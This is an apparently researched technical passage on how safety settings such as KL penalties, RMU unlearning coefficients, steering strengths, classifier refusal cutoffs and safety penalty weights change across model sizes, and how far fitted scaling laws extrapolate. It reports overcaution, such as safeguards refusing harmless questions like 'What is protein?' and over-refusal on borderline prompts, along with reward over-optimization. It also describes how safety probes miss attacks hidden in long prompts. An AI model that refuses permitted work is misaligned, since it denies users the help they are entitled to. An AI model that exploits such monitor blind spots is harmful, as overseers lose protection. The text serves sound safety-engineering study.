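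The best learning rate also stopped transferring when weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was used. This may be because common software libraries multiply the decay by the learning rate. μP lowers the learning rate of the hidden weights 64-fold between widths of 128 and 8,192, so the same decay setting shrinks those weights 64 times more slowly in the wide model. To work around this, Lingle left weight decay out of the small model's runs and used it only on the large one.

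Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, had more success with weight decay. The company tested μP with Muon, a newer optimizer, on models from 70 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and reported that both the learning rate and the weight decay transferred. It also models the remaining error. If the best setting for an infinitely wide network is x*, the best setting at width w is approximately

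$$x^*(w) = x^* - \frac{a}{w}$$

where a is a constant that depends on the network and the loss. Each doubling of the width halves the remaining distance to x*. Essential AI therefore searched a grid of 8 × 8 values on the narrowest model, then 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 grids with closer spacing on wider ones. A full 8 × 8 search at 3.7 billion parameters would have taken almost 820,000 processor hours.

The final model did better than all the narrower ones, but larger models normally do. Essential AI ran only one combination at 3.7 billion parameters, so the direct evidence that the best values stayed the same ends at 2.4 billion.

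A developer could use the same narrowing search in post-training, on learning rate and λ together. The search relies on the best values changing smoothly with width, which may not happen in post-training. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs, the Pythia policy that failed was the middle of three sizes, so a developer who narrowed the grid around the smallest model's best settings would have had no warning.

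### What does not transfer, and where λ belongs

Yang and colleagues classify settings by whether they transfer. The learning rate, its schedule, the optimizer's momentum and the scale of the starting weights transfer across width, and theory supports this. In their experiments, these settings also mostly transferred across depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, though without a theoretical guarantee. Exceptions include the scale of the starting weights, which transferred poorly across depth.

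Settings that mainly regularize the model, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay, don't transfer between model sizes. The right amount of regularization depends on the amount of data as well as model size, and μP accounts only for size. Tensor Programs V predicts the same difficulty when fine-tuning on small datasets. The fine-tuning settings for its BERT models were picked by hand after the full-sized versions were trained, rather than transferred from smaller models.

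This may explain why Essential AI could transfer weight decay. Its pretraining runs never repeated any data, so the models had little opportunity to memorize it and regularization mattered less.

λ is closer to dropout than to the learning rate, because its best value depends on the reward model and the preference data behind it. Width doesn't change its units either. KL divergence comes from the probabilities of responses, and a nat means the same in a narrow model as in a wide one. μP therefore has nothing to correct in λ itself, and what does change the effect of λ (the spread of the rewards and the length of the responses) lies outside its rules.

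μP may help more with a stopping point measured in steps. If a larger policy moves further per step, it reaches any given KL divergence in fewer steps, and a step count copied from a smaller policy will be too high. Matching the size of the updates across widths should bring the two counts closer together. However, μP predicts which settings give the lowest training loss, not where the gold reward peaks, so two policies could follow the same proxy reward curve and still peak at different steps.

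The theory also assumes that training starts from random weights, whereas post-training starts from pretrained weights. It may still help explain Raychev and colleagues' runs. Parameter count grows roughly with the square of width, so the 8-billion-parameter policy was probably three to four times as wide as the 0.6-billion one. Under the μP rule for Adam, its hidden weights should have had about a quarter to a third of the smaller policy's learning rate, but both policies used the same rate. This could have hastened the larger policy's early peak with a reasoning judge, but it can't be the whole cause, because the early peak disappeared with a direct judge.

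### A new sweep at each size

When OpenAI trained models of 6 and 175 billion parameters to summarize books, it searched for the learning rate separately at each size. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports separate sweeps for imitation training, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, though the reinforcement learning sweep at 175 billion parameters was rough. The researchers changed λ far less, using 0.02 for most runs.

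This division of effort fits the theory, since the learning rate is the setting whose meaning depends on width. Searching for the learning rate also takes a lot of compute, and the search was crudest on the model where a bad value wastes the most. Copying the learning rate from one model size to another can go badly in fine-tuning, as it did between the two sizes in Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs.

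The best sampling temperature also differed between the two model sizes. Sampling divides the model's raw scores for each possible next token by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature favors the most likely tokens. For models trained only on demonstrations, the best temperature for summarizing short passages, as judged by human raters, was around 0.6 at 6 billion parameters and around 0.3 at 175 billion. For summaries of whole books, 0.6 was again best for the smaller model, but the larger one did about equally well at every temperature tried.

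### A fixed length for activations of different sizes

The values a layer computes for a token, called its activations, form a vector. The vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the typical entry stays the same size, making a layer four times as wide doubles the norm of its activations. Norms also differ between layers of the same model.

Some safety methods change activations by a fixed amount. Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method that later papers call representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The paper applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, open models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell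 nearly to the 25% expected from guessing.

RMU draws a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and trains the model so that its activations h on hazardous text move towards a vector of length c in that direction. The loss on hazardous text is

$$\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2$$

A second term, with its own weight, keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) set c to 6.5 in experiments with 7-billion-parameter models.

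Whether a coefficient c of 6.5 is large or small depends on the norm of the activations h. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that unlearning can work when c is greater than the norm of the activations on the hazardous text. If two hypothetical models had norms of 5 and 20 on that text, a c of 6.5 would meet this condition only in the first.

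| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 5 | 20 |
| c = 6.5 as a multiple of the norm | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| c needed for a multiple of 1.3 | 6.5 | 26 |

At c = 6.5, model A meets the condition and model B falls well short of it. If the random direction is roughly perpendicular to the activations, the loss on hazardous text starts at 5² + 6.5², or about 67, in model A and at about 442 in model B. Relative to that loss, the same weight on ordinary text would be less than a sixth as large in model B, so a setting that protected model A's other abilities might not protect model B's.

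The same arithmetic applies to steering, in which a developer adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 6.5 rotates an activation of norm 5 by 52 degrees, but one of norm 20 by only 18 degrees. A steering strength that greatly changes one model's answers may therefore have little effect on another's.

### Strength as a multiple of the norm

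*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* also proposes Adaptive RMU, which replaces c with a fixed multiple of the activation norm, measured in the original model for each piece of hazardous text. With a multiple of 1.3, the coefficient would be 6.5 for model A and 26 for model B. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, adopted the same scaling and credits it with making unlearning more stable.

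A developer still has to find the factor by grid search, as the paper that proposed the method acknowledges. With a fixed c, the search covers every combination of c and layer, because each layer has its own norm. A factor doesn't need a separate search for each layer, which divides the size of the search by the number of layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) searched strengths from 1 to 170 in steps of 10 for both RMU and Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B.

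*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) ran a grid search for RMU on Llama-3 8B and found that most combinations of settings either left the model unaffected or significantly damaged its general ability.

Model size explains only part of the variation. *Beyond Forgetting* also tuned several other unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, which are nominally the same size. For a DPO-based method, the best weights on ordinary text were 30 for biology and 50 for cybersecurity on Zephyr, but 10 and 5 on Mistral. The weights came from a grid search, so some of the tenfold gap for cybersecurity may be noise.

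Setting strength relative to the norm doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied both versions of RMU to four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On Zephyr-7B, plain RMU reduced accuracy on some sets of WMDP questions to 26–27%, close to guessing, while Adaptive RMU reduced it to 43% at the lowest. On Qwen3-32B, the lowest figures were 61% with plain RMU and 57% with Adaptive RMU. The strength may have been too low for the 32-billion-parameter model, or its knowledge may have been harder to remove at any strength. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

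Adaptive RMU, reward whitening, and cutoffs set at a percentile of a model's own scores all express a setting relative to a quantity measured on the model in use. For an activation coefficient, the developer can measure that quantity without any training, by running the hazardous text once through the unmodified model and recording the activation norm at the chosen layer. Multiplying this norm by the factor found on a smaller model gives a starting strength, and a short sweep on either side of it on the large model would show whether the factor has changed.

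## Refusal cutoffs and classifier thresholds

A refusal cutoff has the same weakness as an activation coefficient, because its scale is specific to one classifier. One classifier may give a score of 0.8 to a request that is almost certainly harmful, while another gives the same score to a routine chemistry question. The right cutoff also depends on who sends the requests and how much damage a harmful answer could do, and both can change when a developer moves to a more capable model.

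### Choosing a cutoff

Developers choose a cutoff by running the classifier on a validation set, a collection of examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and comparing the errors at each possible cutoff. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff of 2.33 then blocks 1% of the harmless requests and 75% of the harmful ones.

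When Meta trained Llama 2, published in 2023, it used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, the safety score was used as the reward if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score was used. The 0.15 threshold changed the reward during training rather than blocking responses.

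On Meta's safety test set, a threshold of 0.15 had 89% precision and 55% recall, meaning that 89% of the responses below it were unsafe and 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, the policy could still earn reward for the helpfulness of those unsafe responses. A higher threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have taken the helpfulness reward away from more safe responses.

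Meta did not say how it weighed one error against the other, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are small classifiers that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the cutoff with the lowest weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for blocking ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for blocking harmless questions about security. Because their validation set contained only ordinary prompts and attacks, one extra percentage point of false positives counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. In the bell-curve example, those weights put the cutoff at 2.27, where it blocks 1.2% of harmless requests and 77% of harmful ones.

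A developer can instead fix the false positive rate and accept whatever recall results. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers set each cutoff so that the classifier would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method requires only ordinary traffic, which is easier to collect than realistic harmful examples, but it requires a lot of it. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, 0.1% is ten conversations, and chance alone would typically move that count by about a third. Reducing the error to 10% of the count takes about 100,000 conversations.

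### Scores that shift

If the harmless scores in the example rise by 0.5 and the cutoff stays at 2.33, the false positive rate goes from 1% to 3.4%. If the harmful scores fall by 0.5 instead, recall drops from 75% to 57%.

The extra false positives are easier to notice than the missed harmful requests. Complaints or a rise in the blocking rate will reveal the false positives, and the developer can restore the 1% rate by moving the cutoff to 2.83, which lowers recall to 57%. When harmful scores fall, however, scores on harmless traffic don't change, so a percentile-based cutoff stays at 2.33 and the developer learns about the missed requests only by testing fresh harmful examples. Restoring recall to 75% would then require a cutoff of 1.83, which raises the false positive rate to 3.4%.

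Kramár and colleagues measured shifts of both kinds when prompts became much longer. A probe produces a value for every token, and the classifier combines those values into one score. Averaging the values dilutes a harmful request in a long prompt. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, because harmless text has more chances to produce one high value. If each stretch of harmless text had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the cutoff, a prompt with 100 independent stretches would trigger the classifier about 1% of the time, and one with 10,000 would trigger it about 63% of the time.

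Short prompts were used both to train the four probes below and to set their cutoffs. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmless prompts blocked | Long harmless prompts blocked | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
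| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The four probes perform similarly on short prompts, so a developer who validated only on those would have had little reason to avoid the worst two. On long prompts, the probe that takes a plain average misses almost every attack, and the one that takes the highest-scoring tokens blocks most harmless prompts. No single cutoff would have made either probe work at both lengths. Changing how the probe combines tokens fixed most of the problem. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

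Newer models often accept longer prompts and write longer answers, so a cutoff that worked for the previous model can fail on the new one even if the classifier recognizes harm equally well.

### Stakes and base rates

The right cutoff also moves when the cost of a mistake changes. Let C be the cost of refusing a harmless request and H the cost of answering a harmful one. If a request has probability p of being harmful, answering it has an expected cost of pH and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

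$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

With C = 1 and H = 9, the developer should refuse above a probability of 10%. If a more capable model makes a harmful answer ten times as damaging, H rises to 90 and the cutoff falls to about 1%.

To apply this rule to classifier scores, the developer also needs the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If the base rate in the bell-curve example is 1%, the 10% rule corresponds to a score of 2.30 and the 1% rule to a score of 1.53. Lowering the cutoff from 2.30 to 1.53 raises recall from 76% to 93% and the false positive rate from 1.1% to 6.3%. The developer is right to lower it, even though the classifier is just as accurate as before and will now wrongly flag almost six times as many harmless requests.

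The best cutoff also depends on the base rate. If harmful requests become ten times rarer while H stays at 9, the best cutoff rises to 3.07, and the classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and only 47% of harmful ones. If the stakes also rise tenfold, the two changes almost exactly cancel and the best cutoff returns to 2.30. A developer who knows only that the new model is more dangerous therefore can't tell how far to move the cutoff. The new model may also attract more people who want to misuse it, which would lower the best cutoff further.

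With a fixed cutoff, the share of blocked requests that are harmful depends on the base rate. At a cutoff of 2.33, about 43% of blocked requests are harmful if the base rate is 1%, but only 7% are if it is 0.1%. Llama 2's safety threshold of 0.15 probably lost precision in the same way during training. Suppose half of the responses in Meta's test set were unsafe. A precision of 89% and a recall of 55% would then imply that about 7% of safe responses scored below 0.15. Once the policy had improved until only 5% of its responses were unsafe, the same threshold would have had a precision of about 30%, so most of the responses it switched to the safety score would have been safe. Meta observed that safety training reduced the number of low safety scores. It still gave a single threshold for all four model sizes, although it used a smaller KL coefficient for the two larger ones.

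### Replacing the classifier

Developers also replace the classifier itself, which makes the old cutoff meaningless. Anthropic's published figures for four systems show this. Each system in the table guards a different combination of model and traffic, so the rates are not a controlled comparison.

| System | Model it guarded | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
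| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and a classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

For the first three systems, the researchers reset the cutoffs to the same 0.1% target on WildChat, although in the third system that target applied only to the larger classifier. On production traffic, the refusal rates were all below the target and differed by a factor of two. A percentile therefore makes the cutoffs of different classifiers roughly comparable, but its accuracy depends on how closely the calibration data match real traffic. All four rates are well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for its first published version.

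An average over all traffic can also hide which users get the false refusals. When the researchers set a probe and two ordinary classifiers to the same overall rate of 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier did. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have missed this difference, which a biologist would have noticed.

How much the guarded model matters depends on the kind of classifier. Anthropic's researchers argue that swapping Sonnet 3.7 for Opus 4 had little effect on how well their systems held up, because the classifier matters far more than the model it guards. This is plausible for a classifier that reads text, since the text of a request doesn't change when the model does. It isn't true of a probe, which reads the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe with its own scores and cutoff.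 The final Anthropic system adds 0.55 times the probe's output to 0.45 times the classifier's, so retraining either one shifts the combined scale.

Kramár and colleagues found that even retraining the same probe with a different random start changed its error rates. They trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

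It is usually hard to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from its cutoffs, because a new release changes the model and its safeguards together, but in June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as the version with the stricter safeguards. When they trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions, which may contain many queries, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, but it suggests a much lower cutoff.

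Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after launch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests with the safeguards on, in which accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%.

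The same article breaks down results for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The effect on users therefore depends heavily on what they ask, and the share of sessions affected is a poor guide to the effect on any one kind of work.

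Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here* (Birchler, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks with no cyberattack in them. Since the weights are identical, the gap measures only the effect of the safeguards.

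In the system card for the pair, Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks, which matches the stakes argument. It expects to block some harmless uses as a result. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the new safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. A better classifier can lower the false positive rate while a more cautious cutoff raises it, so the rate alone doesn't show which of them changed.

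Sending a request to a weaker model is also a graded answer, somewhere between full help and refusal. With C = 1 and H = 90 as before, if a fallback answer carries a loss of 0.1 when the request is harmless and 9 when it is harmful, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to answer fully when the probability of harm is below 0.12%, use the weaker model between 0.12% and 9%, and refuse above 9%. Without a fallback, the developer would refuse everything above 1.1%.

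With a base rate of 1% and the bell curves from before, about 21% of harmless requests would get at least the fallback, while only 1.2% would get a refusal. The harm values are invented, but a developer can generally justify triggering a fallback more often than a refusal because it does less harm to an innocent user. A cutoff chosen for refusals is therefore too high for a fallback. If the developer later replaced the fallback with a refusal and kept the same cutoff, the classifier would block far too many harmless requests.

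### Refusal trained into the model

Refusals come from classifiers and from the model itself, which learns to decline requests in post-training. The developer sets the strength of these learned refusals through the training data and objective, without an explicit cutoff.

Meta tested how the amount of safety data in training affected Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added six different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As the amount grew, average safety scores rose a great deal and average helpfulness scores stayed flat, but false refusals increased. They remained rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The average helpfulness score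 did not reflect this increase because few ordinary prompts are borderline.

Meta also tried generating answers with a safety instruction added to each prompt, then training the model on those answers without the instruction. One version of the instruction asked the model to address the danger first and then offer context or other resources. This method caused more false refusals on harmless prompts, and it could make answers vaguer on dangerous prompts that the model already handled well. Meta therefore kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Because this rule compares two scores from the same reward model, shifting all the scores by the same amount wouldn't change which answers are kept, but it could change which answers fall below a fixed threshold like 0.15.

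Another approach puts a penalty for harm into the training objective. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trained a model for each. The harmlessness model, called the cost model, gives harmful responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score, so its cutoff is zero by construction. The simplest objective is the helpfulness model's reward minus m times the cost, where m is a fixed weight. They tried seven values of m between 0.01 and 100 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 5 and above made the model safer but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 and below made it more helpful but less safe. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than an adaptive method did.

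In the adaptive method, the developer sets a limit on average cost, and the training code raises or lowers m to meet it, much as a KL controller adjusts λ. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that human annotators marked harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts on which the model had previously failed.

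The target is reliable only if the cost model's zero correctly separates safe responses from harmful ones. On test data, the cost model classified 96% of responses correctly in the first round but about 85% in the next two. The limit also applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it while still producing some very harmful responses. For example, if 95% of responses have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of +10, the average is −0.45, which meets a limit of zero.

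Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went back to a fixed weight, but made the penalty apply only when the average cost exceeds the limit. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they can guarantee that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if

$$m \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

This holds because exceeding the limit by more than ε would bring a penalty larger than R_max, and no policy can gain that much reward. If rewards run up to 5 and the developer tolerates an excess of 0.1, m must be at least 50. This brings back the problem of units, since a new reward model with a wider range of scores needs a larger m. In their training runs, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trial, without reference to R_max, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the models they tested. The guarantee also concerns average cost, as the adaptive method's limit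 does.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the model trained with a fixed penalty beat the Safe RLHF model about 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Its training also used a new cost model, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

Pandit and colleagues' criticism of the old cost model is more relevant to cutoffs. That model was trained partly on ranked pairs, and five responses to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can therefore push a safe response's cost above the cutoff of zero just because another response was safer. Of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy, the old model classified 94 as safe. Their replacement classified 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those. The researchers attribute the old model's low count to both the ranked pairs and its sensitivity to alarming words.

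A misplaced cutoff would produce similar counts. If the old cost model still ranked responses roughly correctly, moving its cutoff away from zero would have recovered much of the loss without retraining. Counts at one cutoff can't show whether this would have worked.

### Measuring false refusals across sizes

XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, includes both harmful questions and harmless ones that contain alarming words. A benchmark needs both kinds because a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect false-refusal score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compared 19 models on biology prompts, included a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven of the models refused them between 9% and 73% of the time. If one of those seven rarely refuses ordinary biology questions, it may just refuse little of anything.

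Outside testers also can't always tell a trained refusal from a blocked request. On those 15 prompts, every refusal that *RefusalBench* recorded from Anthropic's models came from a content filter around the model. This fits the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where Anthropic reports very low refusal rates on harmless prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The model itself seems about as willing to answer as its predecessors, while its classifiers became much stricter.

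Differences in published refusal rates between large and small models may not be caused by size. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave several models 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences to screen. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the smallest of Anthropic's three lines tested, refused none of them. Claude Sonnet 5, from the middle line, refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8, from the largest, refused 71 and 18. The three models come from different generations and may have had different filters, so these results don't reliably show how size affects refusals.

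Llama 2 comes closer to a controlled comparison. Meta trained four sizes with similar methods and released the weights of three (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), so anyone can test those three without a filter. Human raters found low rates of unsafe answers at every size on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. But Meta's false-refusal experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the size of the model. The smaller models were also trained on answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter model, so some of their caution may have come from it. Testing whether the same share of safety data makes a larger model refuse more would require training each size separately on identical data and running both the borderline and the adversarial prompts on all of them.

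## How far a fitted law can be extrapolated

A fitted law is meant to let a developer avoid training models of every size. The developer measures a few small models, fits a formula and uses it to predict the value for a large one. How reliable that prediction is depends on which quantities grow beyond the fitted range, and researchers have tested some kinds of growth much better than others.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Has anyone predicted a result before measuring it? |
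|---|---|---|
| Amount of optimization | Both models | Yes, for gold reward under best-of-n and for task reward under reinforcement learning |
| Reward model | Policy and optimizer | Apparently not, for gold reward or the stopping point |
| Policy | Reward model and optimizer | For task scores only |
| The policy's capability, through a different training recipe | Sometimes parameter count | No, though some models forecast benchmark scores that already existed |

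### More optimization at a fixed size

The clearest advance prediction in this field is still from 2022. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before they had any data beyond that point. They then ran n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula held.

The law is a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, so extrapolating to sixty times as many samples increased d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The paper shows the match as a plot and gives no figure for the error.

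Their test for reinforcement learning is weaker. They fitted the law to the low-KL part of each curve and compared it with the rest. But they had chosen the formula after experimenting with all of their curves, and they preferred ln d to ln(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated better, so it was likely to pass an extrapolation test on the same curves. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small exponents, which make a power of d behave almost like a logarithm.

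The study found no formula that predicted proxy reward well. A straight line in d fitted the best-of-n proxy scores badly because those scores bend slightly, and the gold-reward formulas gave extrapolations that were systematically too low. Developers can watch proxy reward during an ordinary run, so a good forecast of it would let them notice a run leaving the predicted path.

The law also describes an average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as scored by a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The winner's proxy score never fell as n increased. A safety setting is often meant to prevent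 a few very bad answers, and a forecast of the average doesn't show which prompts will produce them.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

β fell smoothly with the logarithm of reward model size in the 2022 experiments, and Gao and colleagues used their fitted coefficients to calculate the peak best-of-n gold reward at each size. They call this prediction, but the coefficients came from the same sizes. They don't report leaving out the 3-billion-parameter proxy, fitting the rest and predicting it, which would have been a real test and would have needed no new training.

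Raychev and colleagues fitted the gold ratings of their Qwen3 policies to the logarithm of policy size, the logarithm of judge size and the type of judge. The fit explains 95.2% of the variation across 16 configurations, and they state that it is not an out-of-sample prediction. The fit has six coefficients, but it amounts to two separate fits, each with three coefficients and eight runs, because both size slopes can differ between judge types. Each rating is an average over the run's five best checkpoints, which the same gold judge picked.

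Their own figures show that a fit with a high R² can still predict individual gains poorly. With direct judges, the fit gives 176 Elo points for each doubling of the policy and 136 for each doubling of the judge. Going from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter judge is 1.8 doublings, so the fit implies a gain of about 245 points, but the measured gain for the 4-billion-parameter policy was 163. Doubling the policy from 4 to 8 billion parameters gained 178 points, close to the fitted 176. The typical error of the whole fit is about 51 points, and R² is high mainly because the ratings are spread over many hundreds of points.

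The grid also has no runs that enlarged both the policy and the judge. Each run changed only one of them from a 4-billion-parameter starting point, so the fit's assumption that the two gains add up is untested. The fit predicts a rating of nearly 1,900 for an 8-billion policy with a 14-billion direct judge, a pair nobody has run. It also predicts how high the rating goes but not when it peaks, which a developer needs to know to choose a stopping point.

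Two formulas that fit the data equally well can diverge outside it. For the smallest proxy that Aouad and colleagues trained, √(ln M) and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, fit almost equally well from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the two curves agree at both ends of that range, extending them to 30 million comparisons adds 59% to the measured gain under the first formula and 74% under the second.

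### From an uncertain coefficient to a stopping point

The exponential in the formula for the best KL budget magnifies errors in β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains five reward models of different sizes on the same data, optimizes the same policy against each with reinforcement learning, and fits the law to the results. α is 1 for all five, while β falls as the reward model gets larger.

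| Reward model parameters | 10 million | 32 million | 100 million | 320 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted β | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.404 |

The best straight line puts β at 0.45 for 100 million parameters and lowers it by 0.05 for each tenfold increase. The line explains 97.5% of the variation, and the points scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.0073. If x is the number of tenfold steps above 100 million, the standard error of the line is

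$$0.0073\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{x^2}{2.5}}$$

where 5 is the number of models and 2.5 is the sum of their squared x values. Five points and two coefficients leave three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way. The best KL budget is exp(2α/β − 2).

| Reward model parameters | β | Best budget (nats) | 95% interval (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 ± 0.018 | 20 | 16–25 |
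| 10 billion | 0.35 ± 0.031 | 41 | 26–72 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 ± 0.045 | 106 | 44–348 |

One order of magnitude beyond the largest pilot, the interval for β is about 9% either way and the interval for the budget spans almost a factor of three. Two orders of magnitude beyond the pilot, the budget interval spans a factor of eight. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the same widening for forecasts of pretraining loss, where uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs.

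The forecast is still useful because gold reward changes slowly near its peak. If the developer stops the 10-billion-parameter run at 41 nats and the true optimum is at either end of the interval, the policy loses about 3% of the possible gain. Keeping the 20-nat budget from the 1-billion-parameter model would lose 5% if the forecast is exactly right and 13% if the optimum is at 72 nats. At 100 billion parameters, the projected budget loses 12–13% if the optimum is at either end of its interval, and the old budget loses 20% even if the forecast is exactly right.

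These intervals assume that the straight line is the right shape. But β could instead fall by a fixed percentage for each tenfold increase in parameters, from 0.50 at 10 million to 0.40 at 1 billion. Over the measured range, this curve never differs from the line by more than 0.003, which is well inside the noise. At 100 billion parameters, it gives β = 0.32 and a budget of 70 nats, compared with 106 nats for the line. The developer could not determine from the five pilots which shape is right.

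The example also treats α as known. At 10 billion parameters, a 5% error in α would move the best budget to 31 or 55 nats.

### Predicting large reinforcement learning runs

Since 2025, several groups have forecast the outcome of large reinforcement learning runs from shorter ones. The most expensive test is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on maths problems with checkable answers and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate, the share of answers that were correct, on 1,000 held-out prompts with 16 answers each. To these pass rates they fitted

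$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where C is compute, R₀ the pass rate before training, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B the steepness. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which made the fits more stable.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the run up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the run up to 45,000. Three repeat runs of the 8-billion model put the ceiling at around 0.61, with a margin of about ±0.02. The match held for stable training recipes, but some of the design choices tested became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve can't predict.

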